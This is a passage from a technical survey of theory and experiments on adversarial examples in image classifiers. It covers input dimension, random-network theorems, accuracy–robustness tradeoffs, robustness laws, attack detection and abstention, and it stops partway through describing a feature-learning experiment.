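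When the pixels are copies, ordinary training can't remove the growth, at least if every unit in the first layer is connected to every pixel. Pixels in the same block always have the same value, so gradient descent changes a unit's weights for them by the same amount, and the random differences between these weights at the start of training remain at the end. On a clean image only the sum of these weights matters, so the differences do no harm, but an attacker can exploit them by changing each pixel separately. Adversarial training can remove the differences because attacked images no longer have uniform blocks. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, can also remove them, since equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given total.

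Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that weight decay does work. They also suspected batch normalization, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had used in their networks. This common step rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples. The table gives the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers on enlarged MNIST digits. The images were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

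| Pixels a side | Neither | Batch normalization | Weight decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | – | – |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Batch normalization made the network much more vulnerable at every input size, but robustness fell as size increased even without it. Weight decay prevented this drop and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Galloway and colleagues conclude that vulnerability has no inherent relationship to input dimension. For enlarged digits, this already followed from the scaling theorem. Experiments on enlarged digits can't show what happens when the extra pixels hold real detail.

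Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran one test of that kind, using about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 pixels a side and in smaller versions. Ordinary networks again became more vulnerable as the images grew. With adversarial training, however, networks achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the smaller ones, whereas in the 2026 study even adversarially trained networks lost robustness per pixel. Differences in method could explain this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied the strength of adversarial training and compared networks of equal accuracy, under attacks of only 0.08% of the pixel range. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the same training settings at every resolution, and settings that suit 64-pixel images may be too weak for 400-pixel images.

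Training also changes a network much more at the training images than elsewhere. On enlarged CIFAR-10, the gradients at training images shrank during training and stopped depending on n, even without any defence. The gradients at test images grew during training and remained proportional to √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network reverts to something like its initial gradients away from its training examples.

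### Networks with random weights

If that is right, we can learn about trained networks from theorems about untrained ones. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covered random ReLU networks in which each layer is smaller than the one before. In most of these networks, most inputs x have an adversarial example at a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, and gradient descent with small steps finds it. An untrained network has no right answers, so "adversarial" here only means that the output changes sign.

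Later results required fewer assumptions. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that one step along the gradient is enough, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to deeper networks, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the restriction on width and did not have to prove that the network is nearly linear around the input.

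Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, gave a much simpler proof, based on concentration of measure. It is easiest to follow for a fully connected network:

1. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer, and the rotated weights are exactly as likely as the original ones. A fixed photograph is therefore in the same position as a random point on a sphere.
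2. Suppose the activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x). The network's outputs at x and −x then have opposite signs, so each sign covers half of the sphere.
3. In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to both halves.

The output therefore changes sign within a distance of τ·‖x‖/√(n − 2) with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32). For a probability of 95%, this distance is 20% of ‖x‖ at n = 3,072 and 2.8% at n = 150,528. Gilmer and colleagues applied the same geometry to random data and a fixed classifier. Daniely's proof uses a random network and holds for any input, so it applies whether or not photographs are localized.

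Daniely also proved the result for random convolutional networks of any fixed depth, including ReLU networks, with the number of channels at each position in place of n. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so its weights are symmetric only under rotations that act the same way at every position. A colour photograph has three channels, too few for the formula to guarantee anything.

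These theorems extend to trained networks if training barely moves the weights. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proved that networks trained in this "lazy" way remain vulnerable whatever the training algorithm. The weights of networks that resist attacks have presumably moved much farther from their initial values.

### How many dimensions a class fills in a trained network

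Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at fully trained networks. For each class, they studied the set of all inputs to which a network gives a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from images of random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill, using the variances λ_i along the principal components:

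(λ_1 + … + λ_n)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_n²)

This measure of dimension equals n, the number of input dimensions, if the samples vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they vary in only one. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real images of a class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP's sets were just as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

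Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that fills nearly every dimension must pass close to any image, which would explain adversarial examples. Across 18 networks of varying robustness, lower dimension correlated with higher robust accuracy and a greater distance from images to the set.

The method itself produces part of this correlation. Random noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and if a tiny change is enough to make the network confident, the samples are still almost pure noise. A dimension close to 3,072 then mostly means that every class has inputs close to random noise.

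Their geometric model also explains only part of the effect. It treats the set as an ellipsoid in the space of CIFAR-10 images. A random point is about 22 away from the ellipsoid when the ellipsoid has few dimensions, and about 7 away when it has all 3,072. But standard attacks on CIFAR-10 move an image by at most about 1.7.

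## What the link implies for making classifiers robust

On the concentric spheres, once a network's errors are about as far from typical inputs as its error rate allows, that distance can't increase much unless the error rate falls. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the only way to defend against small changes to inputs on this dataset is to reduce the error rate significantly. This strictly applies only to networks close to the limit. The ReLU network with errors at a distance of 0.18 had some room to become more robust at the same error rate. A lower error rate also allows greater robustness but doesn't guarantee it.

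If similar limits hold for other data, such as photographs, classifiers can still be defended against small changes, but they must make fewer errors on new inputs. Gilmer and colleagues did not assert that such limits hold. In their half-space comparison on MNIST, networks had room to become more robust before their error rates would have to fall.

Nothing in this argument suggests that accuracy and robustness conflict. Yet adversarial training usually makes image classifiers more robust and less accurate.

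### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate network for each size of change and attacked it with changes of that size. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 92.2%.

| Largest change per pixel value (0–255 scale) | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training |
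|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Mixing clean images into the training data moved the networks along the same tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. The largest change raised clean accuracy to 84.7% and lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. The loss of clean accuracy also depended on the amount of training data. With very few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but this advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

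Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness may come from the data itself, and construct a distribution where they prove it does. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has n weak features, which are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η·y, where η = 3/√n.

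At n = 10,000, η is 0.03, so the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06. Subtracting 0.06·y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, so the sign of the average is right only 0.13% of the time. The same change has almost no effect on the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

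No classifier can do much better on both counts. If its clean accuracy is 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19·δ, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. The proof compares two kinds of input:

1. In an attacked input whose strong feature is right, the strong feature points to y and the weak features point to −y.
2. A clean input of class −y whose strong feature is wrong looks exactly the same. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.
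3. Clean inputs of this second kind make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the attacked inputs in step 1 right.
4. Those attacked inputs are 95% of the total, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. Making the errors on other clean inputs instead would gain less.

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy the limit rises to 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves. More training data can't raise these limits, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

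The attack changes each feature by only 0.06, but its Euclidean length is 0.06 × √10,000, or 6, which is the full distance between the two class centres along the weak features. Given the distribution, the changed input is nearly always more likely to have come from the other class. The accurate classifier fails only because the corrupted-instance definition uses the original label as the correct answer. So this theorem doesn't contradict Gilmer and colleagues' result, which concerns inputs that the classifier gets wrong by their own true labels.

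There is some evidence that image classifiers use weak features of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training used only the strongly correlated ones. As they let an ordinarily trained classifier use more of the weakly correlated pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

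### When the best classifier changes under attack

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found the best possible classifier under attack when the two classes are equally common Gaussian distributions with the same shape and opposite means. If the features are independent with equal variance and the attacker can change each one by up to β, this classifier ignores every feature whose mean is smaller in magnitude than β, because the attacker could erase the difference between the classes in those features. Ignoring them lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so there is a tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy.

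If the attacker's changes are instead limited by Euclidean distance, the same classifier is best for every attack size, so there is no tradeoff. In this model, the tradeoff comes from a mismatch between the shape of the data and the attacker's measure of distance.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found that unequal class frequencies can also make accuracy and robustness conflict, even with Euclidean distance. For two Gaussian classes, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust when the classes are equally common, but no classifier is best at both when one class is more common.

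For example, suppose the classes are normal distributions on a line with means 2 and −2 and standard deviation 1, and 90% of inputs belong to the first. The most accurate boundary is at −0.55, with 98.8% clean accuracy and 91.3% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1. The most robust boundary is at −1.10, with 98.1% clean accuracy and 93.0% robust accuracy. An attack brings the two classes closer together, so the most robust boundary misclassifies more of the rare class in order to misclassify fewer inputs from the common one. CIFAR-10 has equally many images in every class, so imbalance is unlikely to explain the losses there.

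### Whether image classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image classification has no inherent tradeoff between the two. They measured how close images from different classes come to each other in the maximum norm, on a scale from 0 to 1, in datasets including Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

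| Images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Typical attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicates and very noisy images from the last two sets. Every distance is more than twice the attack size, so no attack of that size can make two of these images from different classes identical.

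They also proved that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A change smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. Pal and colleagues' second theorem uses much the same construction. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model have no such gap, because normal distributions extend indefinitely and the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

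The weak point is that the theorem requires a gap between *all possible* members of the classes, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. In high dimensions, sampled points are almost always far apart, even if the classes touch. Suppose one class fills the northern half of the unit sphere in 500 dimensions and the other the southern half. The classes touch at the equator, and nearly every point is within 0.2 of a point in the other class. Yet the closest pair among 10,000 random points on this sphere was 1.25 apart, so these classes would look very well separated by Yang and colleagues' test.

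Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sample differs from the full distribution, but they expect close pairs to be rare enough not to matter on the test sets. In the half-sphere example, every input has a close neighbour in the other class, yet a sample can contain no such pairs. People still recognize slightly changed photographs, which is better evidence that the classes are separated.

Bhagoji and colleagues compared the error rates of trained networks under attack with the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve. If a 3 and a 7 are less than 2β apart, an attacker who can change an image by β can turn both into the same picture, and any classifier will get at least one of them wrong. Pairing up as many such images as possible gives the minimum number of errors, and they proved that some classifier achieves it.

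They applied this to 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Euclidean distance. Adversarially trained networks made more errors than the minimum, and the gap grew with the size of the attack, especially on CIFAR-10, where training failed altogether once the allowed change exceeded 1.5. The minimum has the same weakness as Yang and colleagues' distances, because a larger sample would contain more close pairs. Unlike Gilmer and colleagues' limit, it can be above zero even when a classifier makes no errors on clean inputs.

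Together with Prescott and colleagues' ceiling of 93.7% for CIFAR-10, these results suggest that current networks are far less robust than the data allow. However, all of the ceilings are estimated from samples, and none provides a method for training a network that gets closer.

### Robustness on training images and on new ones

On the images used for training, networks can be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was right on 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. So the network was large enough to be accurate and robust on 50,000 photographs, and the problem was generalization. This doesn't prove that it could do as well on new images, since a network can memorize its training images.

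Better generalization improved both figures. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the network's output around each image. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a stronger penalty, clean accuracy barely changed, while robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. (These figures come from a PGD attack with only ten steps, so the true robust accuracy is probably lower.)

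This loosely agrees with Gilmer and colleagues' conditional claim. Robustness on new photographs seems to depend on generalization, but the clean error rate is a poor measure of the kind of generalization required, since ordinary networks have the lowest clean error but almost no robustness.

### The data that robustness requires

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt et al. (2018) proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In their model, an input of class y (+1 or −1) is y·θ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of its n values. The vector θ has length √n, and σ is at most a constant times n^(1/4).

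One training example is then enough for high clean accuracy. Suppose n = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 6. A linear classifier can use the training example multiplied by its label as its weights w. On a new input x of class +1, the score w·x averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who changes each value by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4.9, so at ε = 0.25 the score falls by about 12,100 and robust accuracy is about 28%. Averaging several examples keeps θ and reduces the noise in the weights. With five examples, the same attack lowers the score by about 5,700, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

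In general, averaging k examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√k, and the attack becomes harmless roughly when ε·σ/√k is small. Because σ grows as n^(1/4), the required number of examples is proportional to

ε² · √n

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If θ is drawn at random, any algorithm trained on fewer than a constant times ε²·√n/ln(n) examples has a robust error close to 50%. Bhagoji and colleagues later found the exact minimum error for any number of examples in this model, which removed the ln(n) gap between the two results.

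At a fixed ε, the 49-fold increase in dimension from a CIFAR-10 image to a 224 by 224 photograph raises the requirement only about seven-fold. The theorem doesn't give a number for real images.

The number of extra training examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every input value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 needs no extra ones, because rounding removes the perturbation. MNIST digits resemble this second model, which helps explain why robustness was so much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, robust accuracy kept improving with more training images after clean accuracy had levelled off.

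### The network size that smooth fitting requires

A model's robustness may depend on its size as well as its training data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. If this constant is L, changing the output by 1 requires changing the input by at least 1/L.

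Let m be the number of training examples, n the input dimension and p the number of parameters. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The function depends smoothly on its p parameters, and none of the parameters is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√n of its average on nearly all inputs. A mixture of such distributions is also allowed.
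- The labels contain noise with variance σ² that the inputs cannot predict.

If the function's mean squared error on the training set is below σ² by at least some margin Δ, then, up to logarithmic factors,

L ≥ (Δ/σ) · √(m·n/p)

A network with about as many parameters as examples can fit the data, but L is then at least of order √n. To keep L constant as n grows, the network needs about m·n parameters.

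The proof uses concentration of measure in a new way. Suppose the labels are random, and consider a single function with Lipschitz constant L. Its outputs cluster around their average, so they can't often be near both +1 and −1. For at least one label, the function gives the right output with probability at most about exp(−n/L²). About half of the m examples have that label, so the chance of fitting them all is about exp(−m·n/L²), ignoring constants. Among N functions, one is likely to fit only if ln(N) is at least about m·n/L². A family with p parameters behaves roughly like a finite one with ln(N) equal to p, which gives the limit.

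Bubeck and Sellke also show that about m·n parameters are enough. Random points on the unit sphere are nearly always more than 1 apart, so we can put a smooth bump of radius 1 around each training point, with a height equal to the point's label. Each training point then lies within only its own bump, so the sum of the bumps fits every label.

But a new random point is also more than 1 away from all the training points, so this function outputs zero for nearly every new input. It is smooth and fits the training data perfectly, but it is useless for classifying new inputs. This is unavoidable when the data come from a single isoperimetric distribution, because every smooth function is then almost constant on new inputs. The law can apply to useful classifiers only if the data come from a mixture of distributions, with different classes mostly in different parts of the mixture.

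Bubeck and Sellke made a rough estimate for ImageNet, which they call highly speculative. They took 14 million images and assumed an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. This gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The result depends heavily on the effective dimension. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would give roughly 0.6 billion parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. (They warn that such estimates may not be the right ones for isoperimetry, because a distribution confined to a smaller region behaves as if it had more dimensions.)

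The factor of n also depends on assuming isoperimetry, but the measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that photographs are much less concentrated than random noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proved versions of the law without this assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives the limit for general data as only about √(m/p), so a smooth fit might need no more parameters than there are examples.

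Peter's November 2026 paper shows that a weaker form of concentration gives the same limit as isoperimetry, but only for networks with at most about 16 parameters per example, which excludes the large networks that could be smooth. Peter also points to work by Bombari and colleagues on random features models, where training changes only the last layer. These models stay fragile however large they are, so size alone does not make a model robust.

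### Size and distance to the boundary

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces that constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. This is similar to the average distance to the nearest error, but it counts any change of label, whether or not the new label is wrong.

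They considered a finite family of classifiers with p = ln(number of classifiers) and p at least m. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry. If even the best classifier in the family has an error rate of at least Δ on new inputs, and some classifier's error on the training set is lower than that best rate by at least Δ, then its class stability is at most the larger of

(K/Δ) · √(p/(m·n)) and K′/√n

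where K doesn't depend on the sizes involved and K′ depends only weakly on Δ. (The theorem also has some technical conditions on the shape of the regions.) With p close to m, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order 1/√n, the same dependence on dimension as in Gilmer and colleagues' theorem. Von Berg and colleagues conclude that a stable classifier needs about m·n parameters. They extend the result to infinite families by also requiring a smooth score behind the label.

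Isoperimetry again limits how much the extra parameters can increase stability. On the unit sphere, a classifier that gives each label to half of the inputs has a class stability of at most about 0.8/√n, or 0.036 at n = 500, however many parameters it has. A much more stable classifier must give almost every input the same label. The theorem can therefore apply to useful, highly stable classifiers only for mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, to which von Berg and colleagues say it extends.

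In their experiments, all the networks fitted at least 99% of their training labels, and class stability increased with network width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 before levelling off. This agrees with the theory, but the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly, and wider networks could be more stable for other reasons.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

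Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. The usual limits on the change per pixel value are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust networks lose, used 98 CIFAR-10 networks and 30 ImageNet networks from RobustBench. The newest CIFAR-10 network was from 2024. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place for CIFAR-10. Either progress on this benchmark has slowed or fewer researchers are submitting networks to it.

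Standard adversarial training has hardly improved on its early results. On CIFAR-10, it gave 83.8% clean and 46.3% robust accuracy in the 2025 benchmark *PRBench*. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% and 45.8% in 2017, against a weaker attack. The best results on the leaderboard come from larger networks, more data and much more computation. The 76.9% clean and 57.3% robust accuracy reported on ImageNet in 2023 are not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 results, because the allowed change is only half as large.

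*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated how far additional computation could improve adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It fitted formulas to 238 training runs to predict robustness from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. The previous record network was too large for its computing budget, and a better balance matched its robustness with 20% less computation. So even if robustness requires a large network, making the network larger is not always the best use of computation.

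The same formulas predict that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to reach human robustness. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the training runs, and a better training method could make it obsolete. But it suggests that scaling up adversarial training alone won't make classifiers as robust as humans.

### Detecting attacks

Gilmer and colleagues argue that on the spheres there is no hope of finding a feature that identifies adversarial examples, because ordinary errors are also close to correctly classified points, even when all the errors lie in a single cap. Errors that an attacker finds and errors that occur by chance all lie on the sphere, are equally probable under the data distribution, and are close to the same boundary. A network that can't avoid errors near most inputs on the spheres may therefore be unable to recognize when someone has tampered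 with an input.

This shows that a detector can't reliably distinguish adversarial errors from ordinary ones, though it might still be able to find errors in general. A detector that flagged the whole error set would stop every attack, because a successful attack always ends in an error, and it would flag only the 1% of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. But building it would require identifying every input the classifier gets wrong. With two classes, we could then reverse the answer on every flagged input and get a perfect classifier.

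A standard argument extends this to detectors that also flag some correct answers. Suppose a classifier and its detector accept every clean input and label it correctly. Suppose also that after any change of up to ε, they either give the right label or flag the input. We can build a classifier without a detector that is robust to changes of up to ε/2:

1. Given a changed input, search everything within ε/2 of it for a point that the detector accepts.
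2. The original clean input is one such point, so the search always succeeds.
3. Any accepted point is within ε of the original, so it has the right label. Return that label.

The search may take too long to be practical, so an efficient detector doesn't give us an efficient robust classifier. But the detector would prove that a robust classifier exists. For example, a perfect detector for changes of 8/255 would imply that some classifier is perfectly robust to changes of 4/255.

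Gilmer and colleagues' argument covers only errors on the data manifold. On the spheres, points off the manifold are easy to detect because their distance from the centre is not exactly 1 or 1.3. For photographs, Song and colleagues found that most adversarial images were improbable under the training distribution, so a detector might be able to flag them. But many such detectors failed once attackers took them into account. Gilmer and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten.

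### Declining to answer

A classifier can also decline to classify an input when its confidence is low. The theorem then applies both to the set of inputs it misclassifies and to the larger set of inputs it either declines or misclassifies. Suppose that at n = 500 a classifier declines 1% of the inner sphere and misclassifies 1 in 10 million points. The average distance to a misclassified point can then be as much as 0.23, but the average distance to a point that the classifier either declines or misclassifies is still at most about 0.104.

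An attacker who can't easily cause a wrong answer can therefore still make the classifier decline almost any input. A refusal does much less harm than a confident mistake if a person can check every declined input. But if the system has to act at once, as a car does, an attacker who can cause refusals at will may be almost as dangerous as one who can cause mistakes. On the sphere, letting the classifier decline increases the share of inputs it labels correctly under attack only if refusals and wrong answers together become rarer than errors were before.

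### Language models

None of the theorems discussed so far covers language models, so the error-rate argument applies to them only by analogy. The closest result is Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem for inputs with independent entries, where the entries can be words. For a classifier of 1,000-word texts with a 1% error rate, the theorem guarantees that 99% of texts are within 96 word changes of an error. But the words in a real text depend heavily on each other, and changing a tenth of them could easily change the meaning.

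Von Berg and colleagues suggest that their law may help explain why very large language models generalize well. Their theorem for finite families doesn't require the classifier to be smooth, which is useful because self-attention, the central operation in these models, is not Lipschitz in general. But the theorem requires isoperimetric inputs, and their experiments used only images and synthetic Gaussian data.

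To turn the analogy into a theorem, we would need a probability distribution over prompts, a measure of distance between them and a definition of a wrong answer. We would also need evidence that any set containing, say, 1% of prompts is close to most other prompts. For a filter that labels requests as harmful or harmless, the error set is at least easy to define. It is harder to define for a model that writes open-ended answers, because many different answers can be acceptable.

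## Other explanations of adversarial examples

The error-rate argument doesn't explain why training produces errors, or why ordinary networks' errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are so much closer to the images than their error rates require. The accounts below offer possible explanations. They mostly concern where a network's errors lie, so they are compatible with Gilmer and colleagues' theorem.

### Directions off the data manifold

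Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the key quantity is the codimension, n − k, where n is the input dimension and k is the dimension of the data manifold. A curve in three-dimensional space has codimension 2, and the concentric spheres have codimension 1. If photographs vary in only a few dozen ways, their codimension is in the thousands.

To resist every change of up to ε, a classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the manifold. That region has all n dimensions, even if the manifold has far fewer. The training examples all lie on the manifold, so a network can classify every point on it correctly and still be wrong in much of the surrounding region. Such a network has an error rate of zero, so Gilmer and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it.

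Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this with two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, each with 1,000 training points. They added coordinates that were always zero. The task stayed the same, but ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool as the number of coordinates grew. One likely reason is that a weight on an input that is always zero receives no gradient, so it keeps its random starting value. An attacker can exploit that weight. Copied pixels leave similar random differences between weights.

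They also measured the direction of the attacks. With one direction off the circles, 88% of the changes came within 10° of pointing straight off the manifold, and with 500 such directions, 93% did. The 93% figure is weak evidence, because a random direction in 501 dimensions comes that close more than 99.9% of the time. The 88% figure is more informative, because a random direction in two dimensions comes that close only 11% of the time.

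On this account, adversarial training looks inefficient because it trains the network only on points in balls around the training data. In a second task, the classes were two parallel squares of side 20, set 2 apart, with 450 training points on a grid. Every point of the squares was within 1 of a training point, but by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's volume formula, balls of radius 1 around the training points fill at most 35% of the tube in 10 dimensions and 0.7% in 500. A network could still classify points outside the balls correctly, but in the experiments adversarially trained networks remained vulnerable, even with 6,498 training points.

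A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, did much better. For the grid of 450 points, the theory guarantees that it resists every change of up to 0.75, whatever the codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a method with guarantees only inside the balls can need at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour classifier to be equally robust. So high codimension makes robustness hard for some learning methods but does not rule it out.

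Their theorem about norms uses the concentric spheres. Against Euclidean changes, the best boundary is the sphere midway between the two. Against changes limited in the maximum norm, the best boundary is the set of points equally far from both spheres in that norm. Above a pole of the inner sphere, where one coordinate has all the length, its distance from the sphere is

Δ = ( −2r_1 + √( r_1² + 3r_2² + n(r_2² − r_1²) ) ) / (n + 3)

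For radii of 1 and 1.3 and n = 500, this is 0.033, compared with 0.15 for the midway sphere. No boundary can therefore be the best in both norms. But poles are very unusual points, and in a typical direction the maximum-norm boundary has a radius of about 1.14, almost exactly midway, so the average point loses very little. The theorem is about the worst point on the sphere and doesn't show that average robustness in the two norms must conflict.

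A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, and a flat piece that fits between two spheres can't be very large, so the network needs many pieces to classify the spheres perfectly. By the argument in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's proof, separating the spheres at n = 500 takes more than 10^40 pieces, and resisting changes of 0.1 takes more than 10^180. These numbers are achievable, since a layer of 1,000 units can divide the space into about 10^300 regions. But the need for so many pieces may help explain why the quadratic network, whose boundary is curved, could become perfect while the ReLU network kept some errors.

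### Adversarial examples on the manifold of images

Errors on the spheres lie on the data manifold, while in the codimension account, adversarial examples lie off it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found both kinds in images. They built a synthetic dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they knew exactly how each image was generated, they could find the closest point on the manifold to any altered image.

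For ordinary attacks on the pixels, that point was almost always the original image, so the changes pointed almost straight off the manifold. A random direction would again do the same, since very few of the 784 directions run along the manifold. The measurement shows that attackers don't need to stay on the manifold, but it doesn't show that they seek out directions away from it.

Stutz and colleagues searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the settings that produce an image, such as its rotation, instead of its pixels. For real images, they first trained a separate generator for each class so that the altered image would at least approximately keep its true label. They found on-manifold adversarial examples in every dataset. These were harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the pixels more, in one case removing the collar from a pullover.

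They then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. This was clear for the synthetic letters and for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less faithful. The result is roughly what the error-rate argument would suggest, because an on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary error found by searching. Training on such examples also improved accuracy on new images, most of all when training images were scarce.

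By contrast, the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed as extra data lowered the test error, unless the networks had adversarial training. This is some of the most direct evidence that test error isn't the main determinant of robustness on images. The success rate could have hidden small gains in robustness, because a change of 0.3 per pixel fools most ordinary networks nearly every time. But on photographs of faces, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the successful changes and reached the same conclusion.

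### Useful but fragile features

If ordinary attacks only added meaningless noise, nobody could learn anything about clean images from them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that a network can. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

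average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change δ:

average of min_δ y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label but stops being reliable under adversarial perturbation, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model. People may not be able to see such features.

The main experiment had three steps:

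1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat", and save it with the label "cat". To a person it is a mislabelled dog.
3. Train a new network on nothing but these images, then test it on clean images with their correct labels.

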